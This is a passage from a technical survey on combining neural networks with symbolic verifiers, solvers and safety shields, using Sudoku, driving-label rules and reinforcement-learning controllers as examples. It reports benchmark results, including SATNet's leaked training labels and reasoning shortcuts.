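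Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, instead trained a network with random starting states and a little noise in each update. A single run of 64 rounds solved 93.0% of the puzzles. This rose to 99.8% when a program chose, from 128 runs per puzzle, the one whose state changed least at the end. They warn that convergence is "a learned proxy" for correctness and does not guarantee it. For a network without this training, the same selection method could do worse than a majority vote.

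In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) retrained several of these designs on the same 1,000 puzzles with the same budget. The designs included the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a much smaller successor to HRM, and STRM, the paper's simplification of TRM.

| Model | Published earlier | Retrained, at its best | Retrained, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% | 88.3% | 77.3% |
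| FPRM | 94.2% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| SFPRM | 96.6% | 73.6% | 14.7% |
| STRM | – | 92.1% | 91.2% |

The earlier results for FPRM and SFPRM relied on more resources. SFPRM learned from 5,000 distinct puzzles, and FPRM applied its network up to 35,000 times per test puzzle, about 100 times the budget here.

SFPRM's collapse to 14.7% shows that reaching a fixed point is little evidence that an output obeys the rules. The proof that a fixed point exists doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it applies equally to the version that solves 96.6% and the one that solves 14.7%. The same limitation applies to any loop that stops when its answer or scores level off.

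Stopping early can also leave puzzles unsolved that a network would have solved with more steps. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other. These figures are cumulative, counting a puzzle as solved if the correct solution appeared at any step, so a system needs a way to recognise a solution when it appears.

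### Checks that a network learns

HRM and TRM have an extra output trained to predict whether the current grid is correct, and the program can stop when that prediction is high enough. Unlike an exact check, this can stop at a wrong grid. Huang and colleagues tested such a signal on a smaller set of Sudokus with a limit of 1,024 rounds. Stopping this way cut the average to 58.7 rounds, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 95.3%.

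There is some evidence that these networks represent the rules internally. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect rule violations from HRM's state, and by the last round they did so with about 90% accuracy. But removing the parts of the state that the classifiers had used hurt HRM's performance no more than removing random parts, so the experiment provides no evidence that HRM uses this information to find its answer.

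A learned check may also give different answers for the same situation. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained networks similar to language models on records of backtracking searches. At each step, the network had to choose whether to continue or go back. A separate program had already run propagation and exposed any contradiction, so the right choice depended only on the current state. The networks' choices still varied with how the search had reached that state. Preventing the network from reading its earlier choices solved this. The study does not address the harder task of recognising dead ends that propagation has not exposed.

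A symbolic check of the current grid avoids the problem, since the earlier rounds aren't part of its input.

### G-RRM: the network only suggests an order

*G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, July 2026) uses a recurrent network to score every digit for every cell. A conventional solver uses these scores only to choose what to try first. Without the solver, the network solves 91.1% of the 9×9 test grids.

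The simplest version uses backtracking. The program picks the empty cell with the fewest candidates left and tries its candidates in the order of the network's scores. It never removes a candidate because of its score, so it finds the solution even if the network ranks the right digit last. GenCP lacks this safeguard because its solver can use only words that the language model listed.

Bertram and colleagues also tested two SAT solvers, Glucose and CaDiCaL, which use true-or-false variables such as "this cell contains a 7". The network's top-ranked digits determine which value the solver tries first. The table shows median times on 9×9 grids.

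| Solver | Without hints | With hints | Speed-up | Speed-up when the hints contain errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 20.5 ms | 0.62 ms | 33.3× | 0.98× |
| Glucose | 0.35 ms | 0.21 ms | 1.70× | 1.00× |
| CaDiCaL | 5.52 ms | 5.41 ms | 1.02× | 1.03× |

CaDiCaL's small median gain was not statistically significant, and its mean time rose from 4.26 to 4.76 milliseconds (0.90 times the original speed). It spends most of its time on work unrelated to search, and loading the hints takes additional time.

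When the network's grid contained an error, none of the three solvers gained significantly from using it as a hint. Bad hints can also lengthen the search. Backtracking met at most 192,185 dead ends on any puzzle without hints, but as many as 555,689 with them. The answers were still correct, so the network's errors wasted only time.

These times exclude running the network, which could easily cancel out the roughly 0.14 milliseconds that Glucose saves per puzzle. The method is more promising for problems that require much longer searches, but Bertram and colleagues tested only Sudoku.

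### Propose, verify, solve

In G-RRM, the solver always runs last. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) propose calling a solver only when the network fails.

1. The network proposes a complete answer.
2. A verifier tests the answer against the encoded rules. If it passes, the system returns it.
3. If it fails, the verifier lists the violations, such as two 5s in the same row, and the network uses the list to make another proposal.
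4. After a set number of failures, a complete solver takes over.

This is the first of the four remedies, rechecking every output, with a solver as a fallback. If the network repairs one row and breaks another, the system uses up a round, but the verifier still rejects the illegal answer.

The loop returns an answer only if the verifier has passed it or if it comes from a solver that returns only correct results. This proves that every returned answer obeys the encoded rules, whatever the network does.

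The proof assumes that the verifier and solver are correct, that the solver finishes, and that they receive the right puzzle, which they won't if digits are misread. Kong and colleagues also suggest that the system fall back on "a safe template" when verification takes too long. The proof doesn't cover this third way of producing an output unless something has checked the template against the rules for that case.

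Their main evidence that networks need such a gate comes from distribution shift. SATNet, a network with an approximate constraint solver as a trainable layer, solved 98.3% of Sudokus with 31 to 42 given digits, but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34. AKOrN, a network based on simulated oscillators, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, but it needed 128 steps per attempt and a vote among 4,096 attempts. The rules were the same in both sets, so the networks had learned something that depended on the number of given digits. HRM's trouble with nearly finished grids shows that a shift towards easier puzzles can also hurt performance.

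These results justify the verifier, but they don't show that the network is useful. By Kong and colleagues' figures, a fast Sudoku solver takes about 2.7 microseconds for a typical puzzle and 42 for the hardest, whereas a network takes about 10 milliseconds. Their "fast" path therefore takes more than 200 times as long as the solver does on the hardest puzzle. If the digits are already in the computer, the solver alone is quicker and always right. The network is worth running when the solver can't read the input, such as a photograph, or when the solver is much slower than the network.

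The paper also claims success in other fields, but its programming example doesn't fit the loop. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, GPT-4 writes a program, runs it against tests it also wrote, and tries again if any fail. This raised its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 80% to 91%. Kong and colleagues list the 91% as a "certified" rate, but self-written tests can miss a bug or check for the wrong result, so passing them doesn't certify that a program is correct. The method also has no complete solver to fall back on, and 9% of the tasks ended with a wrong program.

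Theorem proving is a better match. BFS-Prover-V2 solved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of formalised mathematics problems, and the core of the proof checker Lean verified every step. A proof that passes is correct for the statement as formalised. This system also lacks a complete solver to back up the network, so it produced no proof for the other 5%.

### Will larger models make the check unnecessary?

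Kong and colleagues take seriously the objection that a large enough network might learn the rules well enough not to need a verifier. Part of their reply is that language models and specialised networks were still failing at Sudoku, though this kind of evidence quickly goes out of date.

In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026) report a more recent figure for language models. They gave GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, pictures of 200 ordinary Sudokus and asked for complete solutions. After a wrong attempt, they told the model only that its board contained conflicts. It solved 22.5% of the puzzles. This figure mixes errors in reading the picture with errors in reasoning, and it is weak evidence about newer models or models allowed to write and run a program.

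Specialised networks have improved more clearly. Huang and colleagues' network reached 99.8%, far above AKOrN's 89.5%. Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system would refute their thesis if it broke the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on a benchmark with a distribution shift, declared in advance. Huang and colleagues' network meets the 1% threshold but not the distribution-shift condition, because its test puzzles come from the same collection as its training puzzles.

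Kong and colleagues also cite a proof that, for any computable function a network approximates, some inputs lead to wrong outputs, though such inputs may rarely come up in practice. Their strongest argument holds however good the models are. Even if a model is 99.9% accurate, a user can't tell from that figure whether the answer on the screen is one of the wrong ones, and for a Sudoku a check settles this in less than a microsecond.

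A related objection is that a language model can call a solver by itself. Kong and colleagues reply that the model may skip the call, ignore the result or translate the problem wrongly. Putting the verifier outside the model's control prevents the model from skipping the call or ignoring the result. But if the model also writes the constraints, it may still translate the problem wrongly, and the verifier would then enforce the wrong rules.

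### Repair loops without a fallback

Some feedback loops use a verifier but no complete solver. Kong and colleagues quote an example from work by Jieyi Bi and others, in which a vehicle must reach each of 100 stops within that stop's time window. With one neural method, AM/POMO, 38.22% of routes were infeasible, meaning they broke a constraint. A later method, PIP, lowered this to 6.96%, and CaR, which repairs its routes in up to ten steps, lowered it to 0.03%.

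Kong and colleagues say in one place that CaR reduces infeasibility from 38.22% to 0.03%, but elsewhere they attribute the 38.22% to AM/POMO. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better initial routes rather than the repairs. CaR's result is excellent, but three routes in 10,000 are still infeasible. A final check would catch them, but the system would then have no route to offer in those cases.

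Orvalho and colleagues tested a loop of this kind on the same 200 Sudokus. It uses a *MaxSAT solver*, which must satisfy a set of hard rules and satisfies as many soft ones as it can. Here the hard rules are the rules of Sudoku and the soft ones are the model's proposed digits, so the solver looks for a full legal grid that keeps as many of those digits as possible. The loop then sends the model a list of the rejected digits and a picture with the conflicting cells in red.

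In one version, the model fills in the whole board at once. In the other, it places one digit at a time, and the loop freezes each digit it accepts. Freezing is safe here because the solver accepts a digit only if it belongs to a full solution. In the 3×3 example, the solver would have rejected the 1 in the corner immediately.

| Model | Whole board, simple feedback | Whole board, MaxSAT feedback | One digit at a time, simple feedback | One digit at a time, MaxSAT feedback |
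|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5% | 36.5% | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Molmo2 | 8.5% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The feedback helped every model, but the MaxSAT solver can solve all 200 puzzles by itself within seconds. Orvalho and colleagues withheld its solutions to study how models respond to feedback. The hints still revealed a lot, because each puzzle has only one solution. A rejected digit is therefore wrong for that cell, and at most eight rejections would reveal the right one.

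Even so, GPT-5.5 left 63.5% of the puzzles unsolved in its best setting. The loop stopped after 30 minutes, or once a model had proposed the same wrong digit ten times. The solver would have completed all the unsolved puzzles if this loop had included the fourth step of Kong and colleagues' loop.

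## Safety shields: rules that must hold over time

A controller for a car, robot or drone must choose an action at every step, and each action limits what it can do next. Unlike a Sudoku program, which can reject a wrong grid and try again, it can't undo an action. Many such controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the *agent*) tries actions, including dangerous ones, and learns which earn the most reward. A *shield* is a separate program that forbids or replaces any action that could lead to breaking a safety rule.

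Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. One form of their shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, much as token masking does for words. The other lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Both need written rules and a model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.

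### A legal state that is already lost

Suppose a car is 3 cells from an obstacle and moving at speed 3. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. It must always stay at least 1 cell away from the obstacle.

A check that looks one step ahead accepts braking because it leaves the car at speed 2 and distance 1, which is legal. At the next step, even full braking leaves the car at speed 1, so it hits the obstacle. The crash was already unavoidable at distance 3, just as an unfinished text can be impossible to complete within the rules before it breaks any of them.

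A program finds such states in advance by computing the *safe set*, the states from which the car can obey the rule forever. It starts with all legal states and repeatedly deletes those from which no action leads to a remaining state. With distances from 1 to 4 and speeds from 0 to 3, it starts with 16 states.

1. The first pass deletes speed 3 at distances 1 and 2, and speed 2 at distance 1. From these states, the car crashes even if it brakes as hard as it can.
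2. The second pass deletes speed 3 at distance 3. Braking leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which the first pass deleted, and every other action causes a crash.
3. The third pass deletes nothing, so the program stops.

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Speed 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Speed 2 | deleted in pass 1 | safe | safe | safe |
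| Speed 3 | deleted in pass 1 | deleted in pass 1 | deleted in pass 2 | safe |

The shield allows only actions that lead to a state in the safe set. At distance 4 and speed 2, the car may brake or keep its speed, but it may not accelerate. Accelerating would take it to distance 1 at speed 3, which is outside the safe set, although a one-step check would accept it.

In this example there is also a formula for the result. Under full braking from speed $v$, the car still moves $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1$ cells, so it needs a distance of at least

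$$1 + \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

### Why the surviving states are safe

The safe-set program deletes states that have no surviving successor, much as arc consistency deletes values that have no compatible partner. In both cases, the order of deletions doesn't affect the result. But every state that survives here is safe, whereas arc consistency left both nurses available for all three shifts even though no legal roster existed.

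The nurse problem is harder because a value needs a compatible value on each of two other shifts, and those two values must also be compatible with each other, which AC-3 does not check. A state of the car needs only one successor, which also needs only one successor. The steps form a chain, which is a tree, and arc consistency is enough for tree-structured problems.

Every remaining state has at least one action that leads to another remaining state, because otherwise the program would have deleted that state. All remaining states are legal, so a car that starts in one and takes such an action at every step never breaks the rule. A deleted state leads to a crash whatever the car does, so the shield blocks only actions that would make a crash unavoidable.

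Each action in this example has only one outcome. When the surroundings can respond in several ways, a state is kept only if it has an action for which *every* possible response leads to a remaining state. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game between the controller and its surroundings. They prove that a shielded system can break a rule only after the surroundings have done something the model excludes. For example, if the brakes fail for one step at distance 4 and speed 3, the car moves to distance 1 at speed 3 and can no longer stop in time.

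### Rules about several steps

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, so the state has to record it. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller fills a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The state therefore includes the water level and how long ago the valve last moved, which gives a game with 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could then fill the tank.

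The team also tested shielding on a simulated car learning to drive around a block without hitting a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface, with no loss in performance.

However, shielding did not always lead to the best behaviour. In one grid world, several shielded agents settled on a longer route than necessary. Only one found the shortest route. It could submit three actions ranked by preference and was not penalised when the shield overruled it.

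If a shield replaces an agent's unsafe actions, the agent may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep this form of shield running after training. CASPER's guarantee likewise lasts only while its layer stays in place.

### Shields that allow some risk

These classical shields block every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a slippery floor, this may rule out almost every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced shields that follow the rules only with high probability. Such shields reduce the risk of a violation but don't eliminate it, and many don't guarantee a limit on the overall risk.

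One reason is that small risks add up. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied shields that allow an action if the risk is at most $\lambda$, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. But the agent may take another permitted risk at the next step. They prove that the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at most

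$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n,$$

provided that the sensors are perfect and the shield always leaves at least one action. With $\lambda = 1\%$, this bound reaches 63% after 100 steps.

A second difficulty is that a shield observes only the current run. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two corridors. Each has a safe route and a route on which the robot always crashes, and the permitted crash probability is 50%. A robot that takes the bad route in only one corridor, whether left or right, stays within the limit, but a robot that takes it in both always crashes. A shield that allows the bad route in both corridors is therefore unsafe, while one that blocks it in either corridor interferes with a robot that was within the limit.

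*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this form to prove a general result. When the permitted risk is zero, the classical shield is safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some problems have no shield with both properties.

Their own shields prioritize safety. One of them, the online shield, starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the choices the agent proposed and adds one to the allowed list if even the most dangerous agent that could follow the enlarged list would stay within the limit.

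The shield has to wait until the run is over before it updates. If it updated immediately, it would allow the bad route in whichever corridor the coin selected, because allowing the bad route in only one corridor keeps the risk at 50%. The robot would then crash every time, although each version of the shield is safe when used unchanged.

The table shows how three shields performed with agents trained to maximise reward without regard for safety. The δ-shield, a common type, blocks any action that is riskier than the safest one by more than a set margin. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The classical shield is missing from the failure columns because it had no failures.

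| Task | Risk limit | Failures, no shield | Failures, δ-shield | Failures, online shield | Allowed, classical | Allowed, δ-shield | Allowed, online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.4% |
| Same corridor | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 93.6% |
| Saving battery power | 1% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 1.0% | 77.1% | about 100% | 79.0% |
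| Drone delivery, large map | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 73.3% |

In the battery task, the δ-shield allowed almost all of the agent's choices, and the agent failed almost 48 times as often as the limit allowed. On the drone map, the δ-shield stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the online shield, but it had no guarantee of staying within the limit. The classical shield achieved its perfect record in the corridor by overruling 98% of the agent's choices. The share of choices a shield overrules indicates how much it interferes, but not how much reward the agent lost.

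Another approach changes the problem the agent learns to solve. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a safety measure to the state and restricts the agent's actions in this larger problem. The paper proves that the agent stays within the limit throughout training and can still find the best safe behaviour. This result is compatible with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that filter an agent's choices in the original problem.

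### Learning the risks

All these guarantees depend on knowing the relevant probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them while the agent is training. Suppose the data so far show that an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower one and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. The method still requires a list of every possible outcome of each action, and learns only how likely each one is.

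Other methods learn the risk directly. The guarantee of *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately its network estimates the risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a network to estimate whether a course of action lasting several steps will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer than a shield that looked only a step or so ahead, and task performance was equal. Without a known model, however, neither method can compute a safe set like the one for the braking car.

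### When the sensors are wrong

A shield with a perfect model can still fail if it receives the wrong state. Suppose the braking car's sensor always overstates the distance by one cell. At a true distance of 6 and speed 3, the shield receives a distance of 7. It lets the car keep its speed because it calculates that moving 3 cells will leave a distance of 4, which is safe at speed 3. The true distance after the move is 3, and the car can no longer avoid a crash.

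Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured the effect in a simulation of an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. The model has 15 safe states, which represent the aircraft's position and heading, and one failure state. A shield with access to the true state would never let the aircraft leave the safe states. But the shields tested had only the output of a neural network, whose error rates came from data on real taxiing images.

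The simplest shield uses only the latest camera reading. It calculates the probability that an action is safe and allows the action if that probability reaches a threshold. A second shield also uses earlier readings and actions. The third, called Envelope, does the same but accounts for uncertainty about the network's error rates. It calculates a range for the probability that an action is safe and compares the lowest value with the threshold. If the range is 54% to 87% and the threshold is 60%, Envelope blocks the action.

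Each shield controlled 200 runs of 20 steps. A run counted as "stuck" if the shield blocked every action.

| Information used | Threshold | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 0.85 | 64.0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Latest reading | 0.95 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All readings | 0.90 | 36.0% | 1.0% | 63.0% |
| All readings, uncertain error rates (Envelope) | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53.0% |

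The low failure rate in the second row is misleading because no run finished. Envelope failed less often than the shield in the third row but also completed fewer runs. Its formal guarantee is much weaker than its test results. If the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, the aircraft stays safe for 20 steps with probability at least $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. In the test, 74.5% of runs avoided failure.

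Preventing the last few failures can keep most runs from finishing. In another task, a robot had to avoid obstacles and refuel in time, but its sensors did not directly show whether it was about to crash or run out of fuel. With the latest-reading shield, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced failures from 3% to none in 200 runs, but the share of runs that finished safely fell from 97% to 2.5%. All the others got stuck.

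Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on the machine. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a taxiing aircraft could halt, take another reading or alert a human operator. A system that can't stop safely needs another fallback, and the proof doesn't cover that fallback unless the model includes it.

### ROAD-R: written rules for what a car detects

A driving system can give the same object contradictory labels. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They used 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, in which people had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box had labels from a list of 41, such as "pedestrian", "turn left" or "red traffic light". The team wrote 243 rules about which labels can occur together. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian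 or a cyclist. The 243 rules allow roughly five million of the about 2.2 trillion possible label combinations. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same dataset, also lists the rule that a traffic light cannot turn left.

Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, at every tested threshold for turning scores into labels. All six sometimes labelled the same traffic light both red and green.

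Many of the violations behind the 90% figure may have been missing labels rather than contradictions. Two of the rules require labels to be present: every box must contain some kind of road user or traffic light, and every road user must have a location. A box with no labels breaks exactly these two rules, and the average prediction broke about two. The published averages don't separate missing labels from contradictions.

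Giunchiglia and colleagues tried adding a penalty for broken rules during training, correcting the finished labels with a MaxSAT solver, and doing both. The table shows the results for the detector that performed best without the rules. Accuracy is a standard video detection score out of 100.

| Version | Accuracy | Always obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 30.78 | no |
| Penalty in training | 31.78 | no |
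| Correction with the fewest changes | 30.56 | yes |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 30.78 | yes |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | yes |

The penalty improved accuracy but barely reduced violations. The solver removed all of them, usually within about a millisecond, but changing as few labels as possible lowered the accuracy of all six detectors. If a light is labelled both red and green, removing either label is a single change, so counting changes doesn't show which label is right. The weighted version prioritizes changing labels that the detector often gets wrong, and it never reduced accuracy. In the best combination, training produced nearly all of the improvement, and the guarantee came entirely from the correction. Rule-enforcing output layers such as CCN+ give the same kind of guarantee inside the network.

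The rules describe which labels are consistent, not how to drive. The team kept only rules that held for every human-labelled box in the dataset, so they left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians don't always do. If the detector labels a red light as green, its labels can still satisfy all 243 rules. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no box for the rules to apply to. A shield that relies on these labels could let the car drive through the red light or into the pedestrian, even though its safe set is correct and every label obeys the rules.

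## Reading symbols from images: legal answers to the wrong problem

A driving system's labels can satisfy every rule and still describe the road incorrectly. This kind of error is easier to measure when a network reads a Sudoku from a photograph and a solver fills in the empty cells, because one misread digit can lead to a legal solution of the wrong puzzle.

### The odds of reading a whole grid

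Suppose a puzzle has 36 printed digits, and a network reads each one correctly with a probability of 99%. If the errors are independent, the probability that it reads all of them correctly is

$$0.99^{36} \approx 0.70.$$

About three grids in ten therefore contain at least one misread digit. With 99.5% accuracy per digit, the network reads 83% of the grids correctly. To read 99% of them correctly, it would need about 99.97% accuracy per digit. Real errors may not be independent, since a blurred photograph can spoil many digits at once. The errors would then fall on fewer grids for the same accuracy per digit.

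A system can solve more puzzles than this calculation predicts, because the rules can expose some misreadings and help correct them. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, trained a network that read 98.8% of handwritten digits correctly. Their system filled in 69% to 73% of the grids correctly when it had to accept the digits as read, and 92% to 93% when its solver could overrule them.

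### One misread digit

A 4×4 Sudoku can show which misreadings the rules expose. Every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. The puzzle below has six printed digits, and the last column shows what happens if a network reads the 1 in the top left corner as a 2.

| | Printed puzzle | Correct solution | Solution with the corner read as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 · · 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 2 1 3 4 |
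| Row 2 | · · 1 · | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| Row 3 | · · · 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 1 2 4 3 |
| Row 4 | 4 · 2 · | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |

If the network reads the corner as 4, the top row contains two 4s, and a verifier rejects the puzzle immediately. If it reads the corner as 3, no digit repeats, but the third cell of the top row has no possible value because its row already contains 3 and 4 and its column contains 1 and 2. Propagation empties that cell's domain, which proves that the puzzle as read has no solution.

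If the network reads the corner as 2, the third cell must be 3, the second must be 1, and the remaining cells follow one by one. The result obeys every rule and is the only solution to the puzzle as read, but four of its cells are wrong.

There are 18 ways to misread exactly one of the six digits as another digit from 1 to 4. Twelve create a repeated digit, two leave the puzzle without a solution, and four each lead to a single legal but wrong grid. The rules catch every misreading of the 1 in row 2 and the 2 in row 4, because the other printed digits determine those cells. Many published puzzles have no redundant digits. In these, every printed digit has at least one misreading that leaves the grid solvable, because removing the digit would allow other solutions, each with some other digit in that cell.

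The network may also miss a digit and treat its cell as empty. If it misses the 1 in the corner, both completed grids in the table are solutions, and a solver that stops at the first may return the wrong one. Searching for a second solution exposes this error, since a proper Sudoku has only one.

### NeurASP: using the rules to choose a reading

A system can use the rules before it commits to a reading. NeurASP, which Yang, Ishay and Lee introduced in *NeurASP* in 2020, combines a network with *answer set programming*, a language in which a programmer writes rules and a solver lists the sets of facts that satisfy them. For each of the 81 cells, the network gives a probability to "empty" and to each digit from 1 to 9. The solver treats all of these as possible facts and combines them with the rules of Sudoku. The probability of a complete answer $I$ is

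$$P(I) = \frac{\prod_{i} p_i(v_i)}{N}.$$

Here $p_i(v_i)$ is the probability the network assigns to $v_i$, the answer's reading of cell $i$, and $N$ is the number of answers that share those readings. If a puzzle has only one solution, $N$ is 1, so the most probable answer comes from the most probable set of readings that the rules allow.

In the 4×4 puzzle, suppose the network gives one digit a probability of 1 in every cell except the corner, where it gives 3 a probability of 0.6, 1 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.1. The rules exclude 3, so NeurASP chooses 1 and corrects the error. If the network instead gives 2 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.3, both readings lead to a solution, and NeurASP chooses 2, which is wrong.

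Yang and colleagues tested this on computer-generated pictures of Sudokus, with networks trained on very few labelled boards. The table shows the share of test boards on which every cell was read correctly.

| Training boards | Network alone | No repeated digits allowed | A full solution required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

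The third column corresponds to catching the corner when it is read as 4, and the fourth to also catching it when it is read as 3. When trained on 15 boards, the full system still misread 29% of boards. Its answers to those were legal Sudokus by construction, so they would all have passed a check of the rules.

Because the rules are separate from the network, Yang and colleagues could switch to other kinds of Sudoku by adding a rule, without retraining the network. They also used rules to train networks that then worked alone, so nothing enforced the rules after training, as with the soft penalties described earlier. On Sudokus given as text, this training raised the share of solved boards from 29.1% to 66.5%. On a route-finding task, training with one rule about the shape of a route raised the share of outputs that obeyed the rule from 28.3% to 96.6%, but the share of correct routes only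 from 22.4% to 28.9%.

### SATNet's leaked labels

NeurASP's digit reader learned from boards with every cell labelled. A harder task is to learn to read the digits from solved puzzles, without a label for any image. In 2019 the SATNet paper reported that its model had done this while also learning the rules of Sudoku. The model solved 63.2% of the test puzzles, and the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at ICML.

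A year later, Chang, Flokas and colleagues found in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the training process had leaked the labels. The target for each puzzle was the full solution, including the printed digits. The training program should have ignored SATNet's errors on the printed cells, but it counted them. The network that read the images therefore received the right answer for every digit, as in ordinary supervised training.

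When Chang and colleagues removed these labels, SATNet solved none of the picture puzzles. Its results on puzzles given as text didn't change. Even with the leaked labels, eight of their ten training runs failed completely, and the average accuracy was 11.9%.

Researchers have since solved most of the original task without the leak. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021), Topan, Rolnick and Si first had a network group similar images without labels and added a "proofreading" step. Yang, Ishay and Lee, who also wrote NeurASP, trained a recurrent network in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023). In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2023), Li, Huang and colleagues trained a network to read the digits while a second procedure learned the rules as explicit constraints for a MaxSAT solver.

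Li and colleagues compared all of these on SATNet's puzzles with the leak removed. They also tested the trained systems on harder puzzles, with 17 to 34 printed digits instead of 31 to 42.

| Method | All digits read correctly | Solved | Solved, harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SATNet as modified by Topan and colleagues | 72.7% | 75.9% | 1.4% |
| Recurrent network | 94.1% | 91.0% | 21.3% |
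| Li and colleagues | 95.5% | 95.9% | 95.2% |

The last method did equally well on the harder puzzles because it had learned exactly the 324 constraints that define Sudoku. It failed only on puzzles whose digits the network had misread, and the solver still solved a few of those.

### Right rules, wrong meanings

These systems could learn which digit each image showed because their training solutions contained the true digits for the empty cells. They could not have learned this from the rules of Sudoku alone, which treat all nine digits alike. If a network reads every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, the solver returns a legal grid with the two digits swapped. A network rewarded only for legal grids could learn any of the $9! = 362{,}880$ ways to match digits to images.

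Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The network satisfies all the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols. A network that swaps 3 and 7 misreads every instance of both digits but never causes a contradiction, whereas an occasional misreading sometimes does.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, a paper at the 2026 KR conference, treat the meanings themselves as a constraint satisfaction problem. In their first example, a network sorts images into four groups, $n_0$ to $n_3$, which should mean the digits 0 to 3. Each group must have a different meaning, and training provides only two rules:

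$$n_0 + n_3 = 3, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = 3.$$

The only pairs of digits that add up to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to $n_0$ and $n_3$, and the digits within each pair can go in either order, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ mappings.

| $n_0$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
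| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |
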